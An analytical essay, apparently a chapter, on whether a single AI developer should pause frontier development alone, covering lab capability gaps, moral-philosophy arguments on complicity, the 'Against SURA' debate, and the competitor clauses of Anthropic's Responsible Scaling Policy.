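How long a developer could delay superhuman AI by stopping alone depends on its lead over its rivals. The gaps between the leading American companies are small. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Between 13 November and 11 December 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all released models that scored between about 150 and 154 on it, with overlapping margins of error. Anthropic's model matched a score that an OpenAI model had reached three and a half months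 earlier.

Those scores are a year old, but the frontier is still crowded. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. If one of the three stopped, the other two would probably reach the same capabilities within a few months.

The gap between the United States and China is larger, although estimates differ. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

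Other reports make the gap sound negligible. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes it as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3% in October.

A small difference in scores can take months to close. In December 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 6% below the best American model on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, seven and a half months earlier. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the measured gap also depends on whether one compares a model with the next better one, the next worse one or a trend line, because new models arrive at irregular intervals.

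Gaps also vary by skill. The British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, such as the research model in the Hugging Face incident, so the real gaps could be larger or smaller.

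On these figures, if every American company stopped, Chinese developers would catch up with today's frontier in roughly eight months. That delay would help only if safety research moves quickly. If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, eight months would lower a 20% risk to 18.6%. If they remove 50% a year, it would fall to 12.6%. Both reductions depend on the Chinese developers using what the researchers learned.

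The delay could be longer than eight months if Chinese developers partly depend on American progress. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) among the pressures on Chinese companies. A developer that learns from the leader's models would have less to learn from if the leader stopped. But a stop might also send researchers and investors to the companies still racing.

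Developers can't take back what they have already published. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Models not far behind the frontier would therefore remain in circulation even if every company stopped development.

When competition is close, a company that stops alone achieves less, but it also adds less risk. Suppose three companies are equally likely to launch first, one with a risk of 20% and the others with 30%. If the careful company stays in the race, the overall risk is about 27%. If it leaves, the risk rises to 30%. Assuming a joint stop would leave a 5% risk, leaving lowers the overall risk if it has more than about a 13% chance of getting the others to stop too. If the careful company were sure to launch first, that chance would have to be above 40%. A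 stop that took effect only if the others joined could be worthwhile at even lower odds, though a company might not be able to design one.

But a joint stop now needs dozens of companies to take part, including Chinese developers who are close behind, and they are harder to persuade than one. They need not all decide separately, though, because a single government could stop every company in its territory. A joint stop among the American companies also looks less far-fetched than it did. Martin notes that within a day of Amodei's call for pacing, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Nobody knows whether the chance of a joint stop is above or below 13%, but the leaders' response gives some reason to doubt the futility objection's premise that it is close to zero.

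## Is it right to build it because someone worse would?

A company that thinks a joint stop is unlikely can defend building the AI in two ways. It can say that its choice makes no difference, because a rival will build the AI anyway. Or it can say that it would build the AI more safely than the rival. People often use both defences at once, but they conflict, because if the company really is safer, its choice makes a great deal of difference.

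### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the first defence in a 1975 paper of almost that title, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but he correctly points out that someone else will do it if he doesn't, which a hired killer could also say.

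Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts that taking the job would not be wrong if it truly made no difference, but he thinks this is seldom the case. One common mistake is to treat a tiny effect as no effect. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that when a harm comes in degrees, each person who contributes is responsible for a share of it, however small.

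He contrasts this with an election, where one vote changes nothing unless it decides the result. An AI race resembles both cases. Its speed is a matter of degree, so a company that shortens everyone's time for safety research by a few weeks does a small but real harm. Whether anybody ever launches the AI is more like an election, so one company's choice may well change nothing.

Refusing the job can also have side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead, which the other applicants might not have done. His refusal might make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Each refusal can also make others more likely. Glover admits that these effects may not settle the matter, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might still do more good by taking the job. But he thinks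 a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. A leading AI company is much closer in influence to Russell than to the obscure scientist.

The defence can fail for individual employees too. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, observes that many firms hire every qualified person they can find instead of filling a fixed number of posts, so a new hire adds to the staff without displacing anyone. If AI companies recruit their best researchers this way, a company that loses one of them has one fewer researcher.

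Sometimes, though, a person's choice changes nothing. Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but both have done wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

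*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) explains why a theory that judges each act by its own results has trouble agreeing with Parfit. Kagan's solution is to count the chance that an act will make a difference. If a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25, a customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order. On average, the customer is responsible for one chicken. An AI company's decision to stop can matter in the same way. It probably won't trigger a joint stop, but a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth a great deal.

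Parfit's shooting resembles an AI race more than Glover's job offer does, because several companies are building the same technology at once. If they jointly cause a catastrophe, none of them can escape blame by pointing to the others. But a company that claims to be safer than its rivals would say it is more like someone who fires to knock the gun out of an attacker's hand.

### "Better that I do it than they"

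Bernard Williams's 1973 example of George fits this second defence. George is a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, and a factory that makes them offers him a job. If he refuses, the factory will hire a man who would do the work with far more zeal, so George could slow the work by taking the job.

Williams used the example against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's integrity, because opposing such weapons is one of the commitments that make George who he is. In Williams's view, George can't simply weigh that commitment against everything else, as he might weigh a dislike of commuting.

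In Williams's companion example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 prisoners, and their captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim, a visitor, will shoot the other one. Williams conceded that "the utilitarian is probably right in this case", and objected only that utilitarianism makes the decision look too easy. MacAskill (2013) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that Jim makes nobody worse off, since the man he shoots would have died anyway. MacAskill argues that taking a job in a harmful industry can be justified in the same way if the person who takes it does no more harm than a replacement would. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

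Glover is less sympathetic to appeals to integrity. He argues that someone who lets 19 people die to avoid killing anyone themselves is making others suffer for their integrity, although he would admire a person who couldn't bring themselves to shoot. His criticism is even stronger when everyone's life is at risk. If a company could really cut the chance of extinction from 30% to 20%, that would prevent 820 million deaths on average, and its founders' wish to have no part in building the AI would matter little by comparison.

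But an AI company differs from George in two ways that do matter. George and Schindler reduce harm by working slowly or badly, while a company that wants to launch first has to do the dangerous work faster and better than its rivals. Its discoveries may also help those rivals catch up.

The other difference is that George fills the only vacancy. Once he has the job, the zealous chemist can't have it. An AI company that launches first doesn't automatically prevent its rival from launching too. Suppose the company's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 30% chance, and suppose these risks are independent. If the company holds back, the risk is 30%. If both launch, the chance that at least one AI causes a catastrophe is

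1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44%

Now let *q* be the chance that the first AI, if it works, prevents a catastrophe from the second. The total risk if the company goes ahead is

20% + 80% × (1 − *q*) × 30%

This is below 30% only if *q* is more than about 58%. People who make this argument usually compare 20% with 30%, which amounts to assuming that *q* is 100%.

So the careful company's AI has to work safely and also stop other people's AI from being dangerous, either by defending the world against it or by preventing anyone from building it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans something like this. According to CA23, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause to use its lead for alignment research, and finally let AI improve rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step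 that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed, but also one of the very few fully worked-out plans for reaching lasting safety.

### The dispute over *Against SURA*

On 31 October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended a similar plan in *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on, and employees who take alignment seriously should quit. A country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do.

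Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies stay ahead of the others and use their lead to make their AI safe before releasing it. If those companies stopped, their most careful employees quit, and the world then failed to agree on a pause, the least careful developers would build the AI. Alexander thinks SURA ruins Plan C in an attempt to make Plan A more likely, and that the attempt may not work.

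*Against SURA* accepts that SURA could make sense to people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is almost hopeless in a race, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. All four are serious positions, so it leaves much unsettled.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, took Alexander's side two days later. He argued that safety takes money and time, and that a company can spend more of both if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and competition would push everyone to take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

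Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Alexander the same day. He thinks anyone building something that might kill everybody needs an extremely good reason to continue. He agrees that a global pause may fail and that people should prepare for that, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that asking companies to stop hurts the fallback plan much. He says extreme versions of that request might hurt it, but reasonable ones would probably help, though he isn't sure. He also says SURA wouldn't necessarily be a bad idea even if all four beliefs on Alexander's list were false, because there are other arguments for it.

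Alexander and Mowshowitz both want a global pause, and both want somebody to prepare for its failure, so they disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. They differ mainly over who has to prove their case. Alexander wants those who call for a company to stop to show that stopping would help, while Mowshowitz wants the company to show that building is justified. Mowshowitz's position seems more reasonable when the company is imposing the risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, added that the choice was too stark, because a company could pause for a limited time or on conditions.

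On 28 November, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, attacked Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. In his summary of the plan, the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it "at the last possible moment" before the other companies catch up.

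Buterin compares this with the views of a technology entrepreneur who openly wants America to dominate AI. He says the tone is very different but the reasoning is the same: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we should get it first. People on every side can believe this sincerely, as Catholics and Protestants did in their wars. He reminds Alexander of an old essay in which Alexander praised debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right. Violence works equally well whether or not its users are right. Buterin argues that racing to build AI has the same defect, because it rewards whoever is fastest.

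Buterin's underlying rule is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. Glover discussed a similar rule in his 1975 paper and found a problem. A country that relies on nuclear deterrence might decide that the world would be better if every country disarmed, then disarm alone and be destroyed. But if it asks what would happen if every country in its position disarmed while its enemies stayed armed, the rule no longer recommends disarming. So Buterin's rule can't show by itself that a company should stop while its rivals continue. His argument does show why a company's confidence in its own goodness is poor evidence that it should win.

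Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes part of Alexander's reply. Alexander agreed with Buterin about cooperation, and repeated that he wanted a worldwide pause first and a pause among the safety-minded companies second. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one. But he denied that the next step after a failed negotiation should be to press the better side to surrender, and offered four comparisons:

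- He votes for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and would not ask their candidates to drop out.
- He hates war, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but would not want one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.
- He thinks Twitter is terrible, but stays on it so that bad people don't dominate public debate.

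All four cases show why giving up alone can be foolish, but in none of them might the better side kill everyone by winning. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten its own allies with extinction. Nuclear weapons can deter an attack without being fired, but Plan C ends with releasing the AI. The election is like George's job because one party's victory keeps the other out of office.

Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied on 3 December with comparisons meant to include that danger. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether, if the government stops the cartels, it should reward the second group or arrest its members too. In another, critics of a deadly, addictive social media platform build an equally deadly one and plan to make it safe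 once everybody has joined.

Pace's comparisons capture the danger better but leave out the rival. In his example, the Mexican government has already dealt with the cartels by the time it has to decide about the citizens. Alexander asks what to do if nobody can stop the cartels, and in that case even a sensible government might prefer the citizens to win. Pace's examples therefore work better as advice to governments that can restrain every company than to a single company that can't restrain the others.

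His last comparison does apply to a single company. In it, an employee works at an AI safety company that starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one. The company justifies this by saying its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Whether that is a good reason depends on how much safer the company is than its competitor and what it will do once it has built the device.

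### How much safer the company has to be

Some evidence suggests that companies do differ. CA23 criticises Anthropic but argues, among other points in its favour, that its models are obviously less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's and that it has probably led its competitors to improve some of their safety practices. Both points concern current AI. They are weaker evidence about an AI that people can't supervise, because the methods that produced the better behaviour may stop working when nobody can check the results.

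The best available company can also still not be good enough, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He writes that Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks a careful, well-run company can solve the problems, though with difficulty, but that if the problems are much harder than that, the outlook is grim whoever wins.

If a company is only slightly safer than its rival, even a small chance that the rival would stop too is enough to justify stopping. For example, if alignment is so hard that the careful company has a 58% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival a 60% chance, and a joint stop would leave a risk of 20%, then stopping lowers the risk as long as the chance of a joint stop is above 5%. People who are very pessimistic about alignment therefore have good reason to reject Plan C, even if they agree that some companies are more careful than others.

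Optimism about every company has a similar effect. If the careful company's risk is 1% and its rival's is 2%, which one wins hardly matters for safety, though it may still matter for politics. The second defence is strongest when alignment is hard enough that a careless company would fail at it but a careful one would succeed.

### Spending the lead in time

Plan C also requires a lead, and CA23 warns that Anthropic may have one of less than a month. A month of safety work would lower a 20% risk only to 18.9% if such work removes half the remaining risk each year, or to 18.1% if it removes 70% a year, the rate Bostrom assumed for the first work on a finished superintelligence.

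Competing for the lead may take away more time for safety work than the lead provides. Suppose the careful company's competition makes the whole field reach superhuman AI a year sooner, and researchers would have removed 10% of the remaining risk in that year. At Bostrom's faster rate, a month of work on the finished AI removes about 9.5%, so a one-month lead roughly makes up for the lost year. A lead of two weeks would remove only about 4.5%, while three months would remove 26%. This supports Plan C if the lead is long enough, but it relies on Bostrom's untested assumption that safety work speeds up by a factor of ten or so once the AI exists.

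Even a long lead is hard to use in full. The company has to guess when its rivals will catch up, because they keep their best models secret. If it believes it is six months ahead but could be wrong by two months, it has to release after four months to be sure of coming first. A mistaken report that a rival is close could end the pause even sooner.

The pause would also come when the company was most tempted to keep going. It would own the most valuable AI in the world, and each week of waiting would cost it sales and let its rivals get closer. Investors who had funded the race would want results. Even a company that sincerely planned to stop could decide, when the time came, that one more training run looked safe enough.

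A deeper problem is that Plan C doesn't require the company to succeed before it releases the AI. If nobody can tell whether the AI is safe by the last possible moment, the plan still favours releasing it, because the rival's AI would probably be worse. Anyone who accepts Plan C must therefore be willing to accept that a safety-minded company may knowingly deploy an AI that nobody can supervise.

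### Trusting one's own judgement

The company itself would decide whether it was safer than its rivals, how long its lead was and when to stop. Each of these judgements affects its income. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. Even a sincere belief can have this effect, because a company that thinks the world is safer when it wins will see each new customer as a contribution to safety.

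Like the players in Tan's model, rival companies can each believe they are the safest, though at most one can be right. A company that knows this should be less confident that it is the safest, unless it has evidence that would also persuade outsiders.

Glover noticed a related danger for the chemist who takes the weapons job intending to work slowly. He would have to deceive his employers every day, and might find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life. An AI company that races only so that it can stop later has a similar problem. It has to convince investors that it will keep growing and the public that it will give up that growth when safety requires it, and it will probably disappoint one of them.

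In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), posted on 19 November, Nate Soares of MIRI says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could build it more safely than competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility also has a greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He accuses Amodei of changing the subject in September when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked whether AI could kill all humans.

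Amodei did call publicly for the whole industry to slow down, which is some evidence that he wants to change the circumstances. But Soares's standard requires much more than one public appeal, and it is a useful test of sincerity. A company that builds dangerous AI only because its rivals would has good reason to want every company stopped, including itself. If it resists rules that would bind every company equally, worse rivals can't be its only reason for building.

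MacAskill considers how a person who takes a morally doubtful job for good reasons can avoid being corrupted by it. He suggests announcing the plan so publicly that abandoning it would be deeply embarrassing, or signing a legally binding deed. A company could likewise state in advance what evidence would make it stop, and let outsiders decide whether that evidence had appeared. The public would then depend much less on the company's word, particularly if the company could not rewrite the promise when keeping it became expensive.

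## Can one company make its restraint depend on what rivals do?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version set out the safeguards the company would need before it could build or release more capable AI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the most demanding safeguards now depend on how other developers behave.

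### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The original policy paired levels of capability with safeguards. If a model became able to help people make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, the company would pause development and deployment until they were.

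Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had an exception from the start. (GovAI, a research organization, published their assessment, but the views are their own.) The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

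The promise did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include software that blocks requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop them. A company's praise for its own policy is weak evidence, but the safeguards exist and took resources to build.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections, publishing a list of safety goals, and publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

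The recommendations for the industry are much tougher. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should have a strong argument that even hackers backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It should also have an argument that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic supports these standards but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

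The reason it gives is the harsher form of the futility objection. The risk to the world depends on every developer, so if one paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) reports that the company repeated the warning in June while asking developers to set up a way to slow down or pause together.

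Anthropic also had trouble telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

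Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it might require a pause. Any company that decides for itself whether its trigger has been met has the same conflict of interest, even if the trigger is a rival's behaviour.

Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it begins with looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The policies differ most clearly when nobody knows what rivals are doing. In that case, the old policy kept the strict safeguards in place, whereas the new one leaves them as a recommendation.

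### The clauses on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when competitors' behaviour would change Anthropic's own. The two clauses that can require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields that affect international security. For now, Anthropic applies this definition to AI research, where a model qualifies if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

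Anthropic promises that if it has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so at most the company commits to using its lead for safety. When the leading companies are a few months apart or less, the delay may be short, and the evidence of a lead may never be clear enough for the promise to apply.

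Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or is about to, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then hold back until, as far as it could tell, its own protection was at least as good as theirs. One competitor that fails this test is enough to cancel the obligation. If Anthropic had four close rivals and each independently had a 70% chance of passing, all four would pass only 24% of the time.

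The remaining clause covers individual safeguards. If a competitor reduces an important risk much better than Anthropic does, and Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything in the meantime.

None of these clauses requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic can then go ahead even if it thinks the whole industry is creating a high risk. If it justifies this partly by the danger from other companies' AI, it must use its risk report to compare its models with theirs, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that justification plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit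 Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission. These duties make it harder for the company to proceed quietly.

The clauses may soon matter. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR published a finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That sounds close to the threshold of two years' progress in one year, although METR may have measured progress differently.

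Anthropic's two main American rivals have also said that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a rival had released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its framework of February 2025, saying only that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

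Like Anthropic's old exception, OpenAI's clause starts from strict safeguards and lets the company lower them if a rival is careless. OpenAI must still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which should slow a race to the bottom. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this requirement with very weak ones.

### A promise withdrawn before it was tested

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious. They doubt that anyone will react as strongly to a report in which the company calls the risk too high and explains why it is going ahead.

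Williams and Freund became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise on paper and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund prefer a company that admits what it won't do. They also welcome the reports on models used only inside the company, and point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

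They approve only in part, because they think Anthropic still assesses its own work and could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, without waiting for anyone else. They add that if competition is really the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

Other, angrier critics say Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding, gained their trust, and withdrew the promise when it was about to become hard to keep. Some report that Anthropic employees had assured them the commitment was firm. The timing partly supports this criticism. By its own account, Anthropic restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the requirements would be very hard to meet alone. So it removed the obligation because it expected not to meet it, though no pause had yet begun.

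The exception is the best defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, because since October 2024 it would already have allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. But if that defence is right, the public never had the protection many people thought it had, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression.

The main lesson for anyone designing a conditional promise is how easy the change was to make. Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the trust, and the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A rival considering slowing down because Anthropic had promised to do the same would have to allow for the possibility that Anthropic could amend the policy again.

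### Irving's limited pause

Irving's proposal, which he published in reply to Alexander's *Against SURA*, avoids some of this difficulty by having the company stop first and check on its rivals afterwards. Irving describes a pause that would work roughly as follows:

1. A leading company announces that it has stopped its capability research. It could stop only its large training runs, or small experiments aimed at improving capabilities as well.
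2. It defines the pause for itself, using the teams and projects it already has. It also invites other companies and countries to help strengthen the definition, so that their own pauses can gradually become compatible with it.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them.
4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

A company can begin a pause much more quickly if it defines the pause itself. Rival companies might argue for months about whether improving a model's memory counts as capability research, but one company can name the teams that will stop. Keeping the staff also answers part of Alexander's objection, because the careful people stay and the company can resume competing.

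Being able to resume greatly changes the odds at which stopping is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a careful company is sure to launch first with a 20% risk of catastrophe, its rival would launch with a 30% risk, and a joint stop would leave a 5% risk. If the careful company pauses for a while and nobody follows, it may no longer be certain to launch first, but it can resume and still have a chance of doing so.

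| What the careful company does | Risk if the rival doesn't stop | Chance of a joint stop needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for good | 30% | 40% |
| Pauses, then resumes with an even chance of launching first | 25% | 25% |
| Pauses, then resumes with an 80% chance of launching first | 22% | 12% |
| Keeps going, but promises to stop if the rival does | 20% | Any chance above zero |

An actual pause can leave less risk than a conditional promise if the rival is more likely to respond to it. The table's bottom row favors the promise because the company loses nothing if the rival refuses, but the table doesn't show how likely each approach is to work. Suppose the rival has a 2% chance of responding to a promise and a 20% chance of responding to a pause. The promise would leave an overall risk of 19.7%, and a pause that kept an 80% chance of launching first would leave 18.6%.

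A company's promise to pause if its rivals do will probably work poorly, according to Irving, because companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. To decide whether its rivals have paused, the company would have to interpret their announcements while allowing for their reasons to mislead it. Irving therefore rejects the idea that a conditional pause is always easier to get from a company than an unconditional one.

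Suppose Anthropic has promised to pause if OpenAI and Google do. OpenAI then announces that it won't start any large training runs for six months, but it continues reinforcement learning on a model it has already trained. Google makes the same announcement a week after finishing its largest run yet. Lawyers, researchers and investors could disagree about whether Anthropic now has to stop, and Anthropic would keep training until they settled the question.

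A company that pauses first still has to interpret this evidence when it decides whether to resume. But under Irving's pause, it stays stopped until someone convinces it that its rivals are still training, whereas a company that has only made a promise keeps training until someone convinces it that the others have stopped. This is an advantage of pausing first, though it would shrink if the company was losing money and eager to conclude that its rivals had refused.

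In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends the same order for dealing with China. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show that the offer is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

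### Why a rival might join

A rival may be more willing to join a pause if it expects the company to resume. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a rival that raced alone could expect 64, compared with 47.5 if both held back, so a permanent stop by the company would have encouraged it to continue. Suppose instead that the company will resume after three months, and that continuing in the meantime gives the rival a head start that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Both would then be racing again, with a 30% risk of catastrophe and a prize of 80 for winning or 10 for coming second. Continuing would be worth only 0.7 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10), or about 36, compared with 47.5 for joining the pause. Joining is better unless the head start raises the rival's chance of winning above about 83%.

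The threat to resume is also credible, because the company would make more money if it resumed. But the rival might announce a pause and continue in secret, so the company needs some way to check that the rival has stopped.

A pause that each company defines for itself would be hard to check. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a team has moved from capability research to products, especially when the same engineers and chips can do both. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each company instead log every job its AI chips run and publish the share of its computing that goes to improving capabilities. In their illustration, that share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. During the slowdown, 51% of the computing serves customers.

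Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not be robust enough, since companies under competitive pressure would look for ways to disguise their work. They think further checks could keep the error around 6%, which is small compared with a fall from 66% to 20%. The audit would be less helpful if the forbidden research needed few chips, because a company could pass it and still find a better training method to use as soon as the pause ended.

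### Deciding who judges, and who goes first

Under its own policy, Anthropic decides whether it has a lead and whether its competitors are safe. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information it needs and have to use its best judgement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. That gives the company a financial interest in how it judges its rivals.

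An outside judge would help, but would also need access to the company's rivals. Evaluators who work inside Anthropic can report whether it has paused, but they can't see what OpenAI is training. If each company had its own evaluators, and they all used the same definition of a pause, their reports could provide the evidence needed to tell whether the condition in a company's promise has been met.

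A badly written condition can also leave every company free to continue. Suppose OpenAI and Google copied Anthropic's clause about competitors with strong safety measures. Each company would have to delay only if the other two could show that catastrophic risk was contained. If none of them could show it, all three could carry on without breaking a promise.

One remedy is a pledge that takes effect for all the companies at once, when the last of them signs. No company then has to stop first, but they have to agree beforehand on what stopping means. Irving's plan avoids the deadlock by having one company accept the disadvantage of stopping first. The others may still wait to see whether its pause lasts, so it should set a date for its decision, because a rival can otherwise keep promising to join soon. It should also say what evidence it would accept that they had joined, since it can otherwise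 always find a reason to resume.

### What a temporary stop costs

A company with a two-month lead that pauses for three months could end up a month behind, and it may need more time to restart its training. Alignment work done during the pause would offset some of the loss, as would improving and selling the models the company already had.

The harm to patients is also limited, because existing models stay available, including the ones that help doctors. In an extreme case, where the delayed AI would have prevented half of all deaths and reached everyone, a three-month pause would lead to nearly 8 million deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by about a tenth of a percentage point would save as many lives on average. If rivals kept going and launched during the pause, people would get the AI's benefits sooner, but the pause would also have improved safety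 less.

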